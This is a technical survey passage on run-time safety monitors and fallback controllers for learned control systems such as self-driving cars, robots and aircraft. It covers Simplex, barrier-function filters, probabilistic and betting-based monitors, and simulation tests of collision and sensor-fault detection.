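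Engineers can run this analysis offline from many starting states, or the monitor can run it during operation from the current state only. During operation, the monitor predicts where the learned action would lead, then calculates every state the machine could reach from there under the fallback. It allows the learned action if the whole manoeuvre avoids an accident and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain.

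A run-time check needs no precomputed set R, only a fallback manoeuvre to test, such as full braking for a car. But the monitor has to finish the check within each control cycle, and the result still depends on the model. Simulating only a few of the possible disturbances is faster but proves nothing about the others.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original architecture, engineers have to verify the fallback before using it. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by checking a complete fallback plan at every step and keeping the last plan that passed. The planner can then be a neural network or other software that sometimes makes mistakes. Each step works as follows:

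1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The planner produces a list of commands that begins with this action and continues with a way to safety, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping.
3. The monitor checks the plan against the model. The machine has to stay safe under every allowed disturbance while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old one.
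5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the list unless it is the only one left.

Suppose a car's stored plan is to brake to a stop, and the learned controller then stops working or proposes a route that would hit a cyclist. The monitor has no acceptable new plan, so the car begins to brake. If the controller produces a safe plan one step later, it regains control.

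The proof is again by induction but now concerns the stored plan. The monitor starts with a plan that is safe from the current state. After the machine carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state. The monitor replaces the plan only with another that has passed the check. The monitor therefore has a safe plan at every step, even if the learned controller and the planner both produce only bad commands.

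This proof also holds for a monitor that rejects every new plan, although the car would then brake to a stop and stay there. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. Under this result, the learned controller keeps full control if its actions always leave at least one safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners and monitors rarely meet this standard, so the fallback will sometimes take over unnecessarily.

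In one simulation used to test Black-Box Simplex, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks acted alone. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

The method still requires an accurate model, accurate measurements, bounded disturbances, a correct monitor and a safe plan to start from. Unlike an ordinary fallback, a stored plan cannot respond to later measurements, because its commands are fixed in advance. In the pavement example, a fallback that keeps correcting the robot's position can withstand bumps of 0.1 metres indefinitely. Under a fixed plan, ten bumps in the same direction could add up to 1 metre, so the plan would have to stop the robot before then.

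If a plan ends with the machine stopped, Mehmood and colleagues treat the machine as permanently safe only where stopping counts as safe, which it may not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. For aircraft, which cannot stop, they suggest ending the plan by flying in circles that don't intersect.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Switching replaces the learned controller's action completely, even when a small correction would be enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe safety filters that instead change the requested action only as much as safety requires.

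Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it can never drop below h₀·e^(−αt), so it stays positive if it starts positive.

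At each step, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

|u − u_learned|²

subject to the condition on h and the machine's physical limits. If the learned action already meets both, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can set its speed v directly. If h is the distance to the wall, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α·h. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second until it is 2 metres from the wall. At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and it keeps falling as the robot approaches. A switching monitor would allow full speed for longer and then switch to the fallback, which would brake hard.

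The two methods are closely related. A common version of the condition for step-by-step control is

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, this only requires h to be at least zero after the step. If the states with h ≥ 0 are the recoverable states, that is the Simplex rule. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gradually.

The guarantee fails if no available action meets the condition. A car cannot set its speed directly, so using the distance to an obstacle as h could make the filter require more braking than the car can deliver. At 15 metres per second with α = 0.5, the filter would intervene 30 metres from the obstacle and require a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road but not on snow. The designer therefore has to include the braking limit in h, as the stopping-distance rule does. With Simplex, a safe action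 exists in every recoverable state because the fallback provides one.

### Monitoring with uncertain observations

The proofs so far require the monitor to receive the machine's state, either exactly or to within a known error. But a perception network can miss a pedestrian entirely, and then the true state lies outside any small margin around the network's output. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021), the monitor instead estimates the risk from all the hidden states that could have produced the observations.

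In their example, an autonomous aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position but sometimes gets it wrong, especially from far away. The monitor has a model of how the vehicle moves, a model of the sensor's errors, and a risk r(s) for every state s, such as the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. After the observations z₁, …, z_k, the expected risk is

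Σ_s P(s | z₁, …, z_k)·r(s)

The sum covers every possible hidden state, each weighted by its probability given the observations. The monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold θ.

The model may not assign a probability to everything. Nobody may know how likely the vehicle's driver is to ignore a signal to wait, for example. The monitor therefore considers every way the driver might behave according to the model and uses the one that gives the highest expected risk:

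alarm if max_σ Σ_s P_σ(s | z₁, …, z_k)·r(s) > θ

where σ stands for one possible pattern of behaviour.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of a crash is 50% if the vehicle is on the runway and 1% if it is beside it. The sensor reports "beside" in 90% of cases when that is true, and in 20% of cases when the vehicle is actually on the runway. The threshold is 5%. If a cautious driver enters the runway 10% of the time, then after a report of "beside" the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is

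(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

The expected risk is about 2.2%, so the monitor raises no alarm. If a hurried driver enters 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a 13% probability that the vehicle is on the runway and an expected risk of 7.3%. Without information about which driver is present, the monitor has to use the hurried driver's figure, so it raises an alarm even though the sensor reported a clear runway.

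Junges and colleagues show that the calculation is difficult when a model combines probabilities with open choices. If the model contains only open choices, the monitor can keep a list of possible states and use the highest risk among them. If it contains only probabilities, the monitor can update a single probability distribution after each observation. With both, the monitor may have to keep a set of distributions that grows exponentially. Discarding redundant distributions helps in practice but doesn't prevent this growth in the worst case. Junges and colleagues instead expand the model along the observed sequence and compute the worst-case conditional probability directly, which takes only polynomial time.

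This approach guarantees a correct comparison with the threshold, but it doesn't rule out accidents. If r is the probability of a crash during the landing, a threshold of 5% could allow one crash in 20 landings. A lower threshold allows less risk but causes more false alarms. Taking the worst case also causes more false alarms, because it can include driver behaviour that would make the actual observations very unlikely.

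The guarantee also fails if the probabilities in the model are wrong. If the sensor misses a vehicle on the runway 60% of the time instead of 20%, the expected risk even with a cautious driver is about 4.4%, twice the monitor's estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime* (Skurka, van der Maas et al., 2026) addresses this problem by learning a model with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. In the paper's experiments, monitors based on these models did better than monitors trained on the data alone.

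*Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns the monitor itself. The algorithm uses a model to determine whether particular sequences of observations should raise an alarm, and builds the monitor from the results. An error in the model can therefore carry over to the monitor.

### Alarms that are valid at any time

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a monitor that needs no model of the machine during operation. The monitor tests whether an existing safety claim is consistent with the machine's observed behaviour.

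The claim takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Unlike h, B is high when the machine is in danger. For the certificate to be valid, the expected value of B at the next step must never exceed its current value. The probability that the machine ever becomes unsafe is then at most B(x₀), the value of B at the start. If B(x₀) = 0.03, the machine has at most a 3% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

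When a neural network learns B from data, this condition may hold in training but not in operation. The monitor tests it by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a capital of M = 1 and updates it after each step:

M_new = M·(1 + b·(B_new − B))

The stake b is never negative, and the monitor sets it before observing the next state. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the bets are fair or unfavourable. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

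The bound of α on the false-alarm probability follows from a simple argument about gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 coin, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and stops on reaching 20. Let p be the probability of ever reaching 20. The gambler's expected final capital is at least 20·p but cannot exceed the 1 coin at the start, so p is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and it holds however long the gambler plays.

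Cao and colleagues' monitor can check at every step and still keep the probability of a false alarm below 5% for the whole run. If a monitor instead ran 100 independent statistical tests during a drive, each with a 5% error rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 99% of drives. Cao and colleagues simulated two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. The highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9% on one system, and there were no alarms on the other.

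The bound applies to each run separately, because the monitor resets M to 1 at the start. A fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could therefore have up to 500 false alarms a day. To keep the probability of any false alarm that day below 5%, the designer could divide α by 10,000, but M would then have to reach 200,000 before an alarm, which could delay detection. The bound also assumes that the monitor can observe the state. Sensor errors that make B appear to rise can cause more false alarms than the bound allows.

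"False alarm" also has a narrower meaning here than in the table of four outcomes. Here it means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, whereas in the table it means an alarm raised when the machine would have stayed safe. In one test, Cao and colleagues added noise to a simulated system, which made its certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe, so all of these alarms were false by the table's definition.

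### Why a false-alarm bound does not limit missed hazards

The bound limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the certificate is valid, but not how often it fails to raise one before an accident. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the bound, because its false-alarm rate is zero, yet it misses every hazard.

The betting rule can let a hazard go unnoticed. The stake b cannot exceed 1/B, because otherwise M could become negative. So if B rises at every step, M grows by at most the same factor as B. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the value at which the machine may be unsafe, M can reach at most 10, and a monitor with a threshold of 20 raises no alarm. This is statistically correct, because a valid certificate that starts at 0.1 allows up to 10% of runs to become unsafe, so one such run is not enough evidence to reject it.

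Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can move towards danger without triggering the monitor, but they don't think the monitor has failed at its purpose when this happens. They show how often it can happen in experiments on a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace.

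Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs became unsafe. Stopping the arm at the first alarm reduced this to 19, preventing about 77% of the unsafe runs. Many of the misses came from combinations of task and fault in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. On a separate simulated system with an invalid certificate, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 43% to 23%, preventing fewer than half of them.

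The robot-arm result also required a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to catch fast failures, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With this schedule, 19 of the 180 runs became unsafe, compared with 40 under a constant threshold that kept the 10% bound. They prove that, for any threshold schedule fixed in advance, a false-alarm bound of α no longer holds in every case if the threshold falls below 1/α at any step.

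## Simulation tests of monitors for pedestrians and other traffic

In a simulator, researchers can count both the accidents a monitor prevents and the safe drives it interrupts. The same monitor can score well or badly depending on how they combine the two counts.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues give each test scene two scores. The safety return S is lower if the scene ends in an accident, and the mission return M measures how much of its job the vehicle completes. Averaging over all scenes gives three measures of a monitor:

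- safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)
- residual hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with the monitor)
- availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

The total hazard of the unmonitored vehicle is the sum of the safety gain, which is the hazard the monitor removes, and the residual hazard, which is what remains. The definition assumes that a vehicle with perfect perception drives safely. A controller with a faulty objective might detect a pedestrian perfectly and still not slow down, so it should be compared with an accident-free drive instead.

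Suppose a car makes 1,000 test drives, 20 of which would end in an accident without a monitor. Let S be −1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 for a completed drive and 0 otherwise. The numbers for these two monitors are invented:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented (of 20) | 18 | 16 |
| Safe drives stopped (of 980) | 400 | 10 |
| Safety gain | 0.018 | 0.016 |
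| Residual hazard | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Availability cost | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Monitor A raises more correct alarms than monitor B and prevents two more accidents, but it also abandons 390 more drives. A may not be safer than B if unnecessary stops cause accidents. If one such stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision, A's false alarms cause about four collisions and B's cause 0.1. A's safety gain then falls to 0.014, below B's 0.0159.

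Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a simulated emergency landing system for drones. The monitor sometimes rejected a good landing site when there was no other safe site nearby, so the safety gain for those landings was negative.

### An emergency-braking test with a pedestrian

Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor in CARLA, in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car's emergency braking relied on a learned pedestrian detector. They ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, most at several strengths. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or detected objects changed implausibly from one frame to the next.

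They scored the same monitor in two ways, by the detector's errors and by accidents:

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the problems with little downside when the evaluation counted detector errors. When it counted accidents instead, the monitor prevented only half of them, and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

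Availability fell so much partly because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of frames at random, the car drives for only about 20 of the 220 frames in a run before its first false alarm. A fallback that let the car continue once the image cleared would reduce availability much less.

The safety result is also uncertain. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight runs, and the monitor prevented about four of them. With so few accidents, the true share prevented could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The simulated car also stopped instantly when the brakes came on, which a real car cannot do.

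### Forecasting a safety measure

A contrast check judges only the current image. The monitor that Sharifi and colleagues propose forecasts a safety measure several steps ahead. Their main example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with the help of a neural network, which estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so the safety measure is

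y = |distance from the centre line| − 5

and the aircraft breaks the requirement when y reaches zero. The same method could cover a pedestrian by setting y = (D + m) − d, where D is the stopping distance, m the margin and d the distance to the pedestrian. Sharifi and colleagues tested it only on the runway task and on a car keeping to its lane, so their results don't show how well it forecasts the distance to another road user.

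They build the monitor in four steps:

1. They run the complete system in a simulator under many conditions and record y, the neural network's outputs and the conditions of each run.
2. They train a forecasting model to predict future values of y from the recent record.
3. In operation, the model outputs a range of likely values of y, with probabilities, for each step up to a chosen forecast horizon.
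4. The monitor predicts a violation if the highest forecast value of y is zero or more.

For the third step, they recommend using the pessimistic end of the range. Suppose the model's middle forecast puts the aircraft 4.2 metres from the line in two seconds, with a 5% chance that it will be more than 5.3 metres away. A monitor using the 5.3-metre value would raise an alarm, but one using the middle forecast would not.

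The runway data came from 1,996 simulated runs of about 200 seconds each, with different times of day, cloud cover and starting positions. In many runs, the neural network followed an imaginary line parallel to the real one and more than 5 metres away. This is a useful test for a monitor because the aircraft can follow the wrong line without any erratic steering to reveal the error.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series, predicted violations most accurately in both the runway and lane-keeping tasks. It did best when the forecast horizon equalled the system's minimum reaction time, which leaves no spare time to react. Designers therefore have to choose between earlier warnings and the most accurate predictions.

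The forecasts also depend on a good record of past values of y. On a runway, satellite positioning can supply the aircraft's true distance from the centre line, independently of the camera. A car has no independent source for a pedestrian's position, so the forecast fails if the car's sensors miss the pedestrian.

### EvoEye and the Apollo driving system

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions directly. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor receives a quarter of a second of messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and outputs a risk score for a collision in the next three seconds. To train it, Cheng and colleagues labelled every frame of simulated drives unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds and safe otherwise. The monitor is a small network that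 takes about 2.5 milliseconds per check.

The tests used two kinds of scene. On a highway, six other vehicles cut in, overtook or braked suddenly. At an intersection without protected turns, five other vehicles turned or crossed in front of the car. The comparison monitors used time-to-collision, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and an autoencoder. The autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce the messages from collision-free driving, raises an alarm when it reproduces new messages badly.

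The researchers set each monitor's alarm threshold on separate validation data, aiming for false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames. At the 5% target, the initial version of EvoEye flagged 49% of the unsafe frames on the highway, the autoencoder flagged 11%, and time-to-collision and RSS flagged none. At the intersection, with the same target, this version of EvoEye flagged 65%, time-to-collision 35%, the autoencoder 23%, and RSS 2%.

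At 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% amounts to three minutes of alarms in every hour of safe driving. On the highway test data, EvoEye's rate was about 7%, judging by its published precision (the share of its alarms that were correct). The next table counts whole runs, which shows more clearly what this means for a driver. Its numbers follow from the published precision and detection rates, and a run counts as flagged if at least one frame raised an alarm.

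| Monitor and target | Highway: collision runs flagged (of 25) | Highway: safe runs flagged (of 50) | Intersection: collision runs flagged (of 99) | Intersection: safe runs flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision, 5% | 0 | unknown | 99 | 33 |
| RSS, 5% | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Autoencoder, 5% | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| EvoEye, 5% | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| Time-to-collision, 1% | 0 | unknown | 74 | 29 |
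| RSS, 1% | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Autoencoder, 1% | 13 | 43 | 50 | 13 |
| EvoEye, 1% | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |

Time-to-collision flagged every intersection run at the 5% target, dangerous or not, so its perfect detection rate there means little. Cheng and colleagues warn that stray false alarms inflate the run-level results of the comparison monitors. EvoEye's highway result is similarly weak, since it flagged all 25 collision runs but also 42 of the 50 safe ones. Requiring three unsafe frames in a row still left 39 safe runs flagged. The best evidence for EvoEye comes from the intersection at the 1% target, where it detected about two-thirds of the collisions and raised alarms in only four safe runs.

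EvoEye's median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection, where time-to-collision gave 1.1 seconds. The earlier stopping-distance rule requires a warning about 1.5 seconds before a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road would reach a stationary pedestrian. Because the highway median was 4.2 seconds, at least half of the warnings there began more than three seconds before the collision, on frames labelled safe. Some of these may have been responses to early signs of danger, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision.

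The name EvoEye refers to a second round of training. For six more hours of simulation, the program searched for new scenes close to those where the monitor's predictions had been most wrong, then retrained the monitor on the results. At the 5% target, the share of unsafe frames the monitor flagged rose to 56% on the highway and 75% at the intersection. At the 1% target, it rose from 25% to 32% on the highway and from 25% to 48% at the intersection. Retraining on six hours of randomly chosen scenes helped less, and on the highway it reduced that share.

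Cheng and colleagues scored the alarms without letting them affect the car, so their results don't show how many collisions a fallback controller would have prevented.

### Dual Stress and braking at the alarm

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the car brakes in response to the monitor's alarm. The car uses a hand-designed model-predictive controller, which plans by solving an optimisation problem. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller plans the next 1.1 seconds to hold the car's speed and lane while keeping it outside a 0.6-metre-radius circle around every other car. It enforces these circles with barrier conditions like those used in safety filters.

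The solver also returns a multiplier λ for each condition at each planned step. This is the same mathematical quantity as the price of violations in constrained reinforcement learning. It measures how much better the plan could be if the condition were slightly looser. Chahine and colleagues add the multipliers to obtain the stress signal:

stress = Σ 0.95^k · λ_(i,k) · Δb

where i runs over the safety conditions for other cars, k counts the planned steps, and Δb is a constant that expresses the result in terms of a slightly smaller circle. The monitor subtracts the typical stress from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the remainder exceeds a threshold.

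A simplified case of braking in a straight line shows how stress differs from distance. Here the multiplier is the gap between the acceleration the car wants and the highest acceleration that the safety condition allows:

λ = max(0, a_wanted − a_safe), with a_safe = (2/Δt²)·(γ·g − v·Δt)

where g is the distance to spare beyond the minimum gap, v is the speed, Δt is 0.05 seconds and γ is 0.35. Suppose g is 0.4 metres and the car wants to hold its speed. At 2 metres per second, a_safe is +32, so the condition has no effect and λ is zero. At 3 metres per second, a_safe is −8, so λ is 8, even though the distance is the same.

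The simulated car was a tenth of normal size, and six other cars crossed its path at constant speeds. Chahine and colleagues compared the stress alarm with 15 detectors based on positions and speeds, including predicted gaps, time-to-collision and required braking. They set the thresholds on 500 training scenes, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless scenes, then left the thresholds unchanged for 2,000 new test scenes. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision.

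Of the 2,000 scenes, 309 ended in a collision that earlier braking could have prevented:

| Alarm in time | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both the stress alarm and a geometric detector | 128 |
| Stress alarm only | 85 |
| Geometric detectors only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

The stress alarm gave a timely warning of 69% of these collisions, compared with 47% for all 15 geometric detectors together. Using both would cover 75%, but nobody has measured the combined false-alarm rate, which could be higher than either rate alone. In the 78 missed cases, an alarm sounded too late, typically by 0.05 seconds.

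Chahine and colleagues then re-ran the 85 scenes that only the stress alarm had caught in time, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of the 85 collisions.

They point out that they did not re-run these scenes with the same braking at moments when no alarm had sounded, so the test lacks a matched control. The other cars cross at fixed speeds, so braking at almost any time changes when the controlled car reaches the crossing point. If braking at arbitrary moments had avoided 70 of the 85 collisions, the alarm's timing would account for only 12 of the 82 avoided. The re-runs also don't show what happens after a false alarm. The other cars could not react, so a needless stop might have left the controlled car in the path of one of them.

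### Late, noisy and missing measurements

Chahine and colleagues repeated the test with degraded measurements and did not change the thresholds.

| Condition | Collisions that braking could have prevented | Caught in time only by the stress alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| 50 ms delay | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| 100 ms delay | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Random noise | 289 | 74 | 25.6% |
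| 5% of measurements dropped | 334 | 88 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms delay, noise and drops combined | 1,066 | 181 | 17.0% |

Noise and dropped measurements made little difference, but a delay of a tenth of a second tripled the number of preventable collisions. At its normal speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 0.3 metres in that time, half the radius of the circle it has to stay out of.

The last column covers only collisions that the stress alarm caught and the geometric detectors missed. It therefore shows how much the alarm adds to those detectors, not its total coverage. With a long delay, the alarm added less. The number of collisions that only the geometric detectors caught rose from 18 to 169 with the 100 ms delay and to 308 in the combined condition, where it exceeded the number that only the stress alarm caught.

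Changes to the car itself had less effect on the stress alarm's share, which stayed between 23% and 28% when Chahine and colleagues varied tyre grip, weight and the strength of the motor and brakes. But reduced grip increased the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 402.

In another experiment, a car cut in along the same path in two versions of a scene. In all six pairs tested, stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was free but rose to about 14 and triggered the alarm when that lane was blocked. Stress therefore depends on whether the monitored car has a way out. It also takes about a second to build up. When a vehicle emerged from a hidden side road at more than about 2 metres per second, the stress alarm gave no advance warning, while the geometric detectors gave about four seconds. A pedestrian running out from behind a parked van could cause the same problem, though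 the test used a small-scale car and no pedestrians.

The method also needs a controller that solves an optimisation problem with explicit safety conditions, because it uses the multipliers attached to those conditions. A neural network that outputs steering commands has no such multipliers. Engineers could run an optimiser alongside the network, but Chahine and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing a driver model's reasoning with its plan

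Some recent learned controllers, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output a short written explanation together with a planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined whether a mismatch between the explanation and the path predicts danger. For example, the explanation might describe a lane change to the left while the path turns into the kerb.

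The researchers collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged whether each explanation was reliable, meaning it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for example by citing a car ahead that was in the next lane.

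Among the 100 reliable explanations, human reviewers found 26 whose paths did not match:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the explanation | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Path matches the explanation | 2 | 72 | 3% |

Mismatched paths were about ten times as likely to be unsafe as the others. The counts are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the unsafe rate, roughly 14–46% with a mismatch and 1–9% without, do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, nearly three-quarters of the mismatched paths were safe.

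These figures rely on human judgements, but a car would need an automatic monitor. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the explanation, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane, and asked it to score from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matched the path. Without the lane position, a car following a bend can appear to be changing lanes. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four matching pairs. When used to warn of danger, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the car was within two seconds of another road user flagged four of the unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones.

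The test favours the consistency monitor in one respect, because human reviewers had already removed the unreliable explanations. These included the explanations for eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. A car would have to identify unreliable explanations by itself, and if it raised an alarm for each one, it would flag a third of all plans.

Speed is another obstacle. The model produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but one language-model judge took 3.75 seconds per check, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. A small model running locally took about 30 seconds. A judge that outputs probabilities without writing text took about a tenth of a second, but it wrongly flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Yu and colleagues also found that requiring two mismatches in a row raised the share of the small model's mismatch alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered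 the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

All of this took place on recorded plans, so it does not show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

### Safe movements that fail the mission

A vehicle can also fail its mission without hitting anything. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a highway vehicle that had to pass required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a limited budget. They introduced faults into the high-level commands, which made the vehicle skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much of its budget to finish.

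They compared several monitors over 108 runs each. A "detection" here means recognising that the mission had become infeasible.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Forecast of vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% |
| Check of current mission rules | 44% | 41% |
| Forecast of vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% |

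The monitors that checked only vehicle safety detected none of the mission faults because they were not designed to detect skipped checkpoints. The check of current mission rules detected many faults, but its alarms often came too late, and the vehicle completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri got better results by predicting several steps ahead and rejecting a command before the vehicle carried it out. The vehicle completed 52% of missions with one-step prediction and 72% with four-step prediction.

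Most of these tests used a rule-based planner. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning completed 28% of missions without a monitor, 25% with a vehicle-safety monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

The fallback controller limited the results. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed for the mission monitor, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the vehicle also broke a safety condition, often in dense traffic. In runs without faults, the mission monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it checked.

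### Pedestrian data and the limits of simulation

Very little of this evidence concerns pedestrians.

| Test | Pedestrian data | Effect of an alarm in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Guerin and colleagues | One pedestrian scene, repeated 53 times | The car stops instantly |
| Sharifi and colleagues | None; distance from a runway or lane centre | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | None; five or six other vehicles | None |
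| Chahine and colleagues | None; six other cars | Full braking in 85 re-runs |
| Yu and colleagues | No separate results for pedestrians | None |
| Tsai and Hariri | None; highway traffic | The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps its lane |

The most relevant category in the reasoning study is yielding, which covers giving way to any road user. Only eight of the 150 explanations fell into this category, and only three of those were reliable.

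Results from vehicles may not carry over to pedestrians. Unlike a car, a pedestrian can step sideways or turn round in the middle of the road within a second. People also respond to an approaching car by hesitating, running or stepping back. The cars in the Dual Stress test kept to constant speeds whatever happened, which Chahine and colleagues acknowledge made prediction easier for the geometric detectors.

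Simulated sensors are another weak point. Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's full perception system in the loop, so its errors on simulated images could affect the car, but they acknowledge that a simulator cannot fully reproduce real sensing or traffic. The Dual Stress test used no real perception. The reasoning study used images from real drives, but when the car left the original route, the simulator had to fill in views the cameras had never recorded, which created visual errors.

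Test scenes also contain far more danger than ordinary roads, so a larger share of alarms are correct in tests than would be on the road. Three-quarters of EvoEye's intersection runs ended in a collision. At the 1% target, it flagged 65% of those runs and 12% of the safe ones, so 94% of the flagged runs ended in a collision. If only one crossing in 10,000 would end in a collision, the same two rates would produce about 1,200 false alarms and less than one correct alarm per 10,000 crossings, so about one alarm in 1,900 would be correct. The true figure should be better, because even the safe test runs involved difficult traffic and an ordinary crossing would trigger fewer alarms. Measuring it requires long records of uneventful driving, which none of these tests included.

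## Tests of monitors for failed sensors and faulty perception

A monitor that compares the distance to a pedestrian with the car's stopping distance needs correct measurements of distance and speed. These can be missing or wrong if a sensor stops sending data, a sensor sends wrong values, or the perception network misinterprets data from a working sensor.

| Case | Example | How a monitor can detect it | What tends to escape detection |
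|---|---|---|---|
| Silent sensor | A lidar loses power | Timeouts, plausibility limits | A sensor that keeps resending old data on time |
| Wrong values | Wheel sensors read too low | Residuals between predicted and measured values | A slow drift |
| Misread data | The network misses a pedestrian in a sharp image | Disagreement between sensors, unfamiliar input | A familiar-looking scene that the network gets wrong |

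*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, surroundings, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Faults with the same origin can fall under different cases in the table. For example, a software crash stops a sensor from sending data, while a timing error in the same software makes it send outdated positions.

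### Silent sensors

A timeout monitor raises an alarm if no message arrives within a set time. Sensors also check themselves. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) lists the checks built into a lidar. Some run every 100 milliseconds and respond only when the same fault appears three or ten times in a row, which takes about 0.3 or 1 second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 or 14 metres in that time. Another check runs once a second and needs five detections, during which the car travels about 69 metres. The lidar responds to faults in the laser's firing signal at the first detection.

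Waiting for repeated detections reduces false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly finds a fault 1% of the time and runs ten times a second. A monitor that needs only one detection would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, while one that needs three in a row would raise about one every 28 hours. This assumes the errors are independent, but a source of interference could easily disturb three checks in a row.

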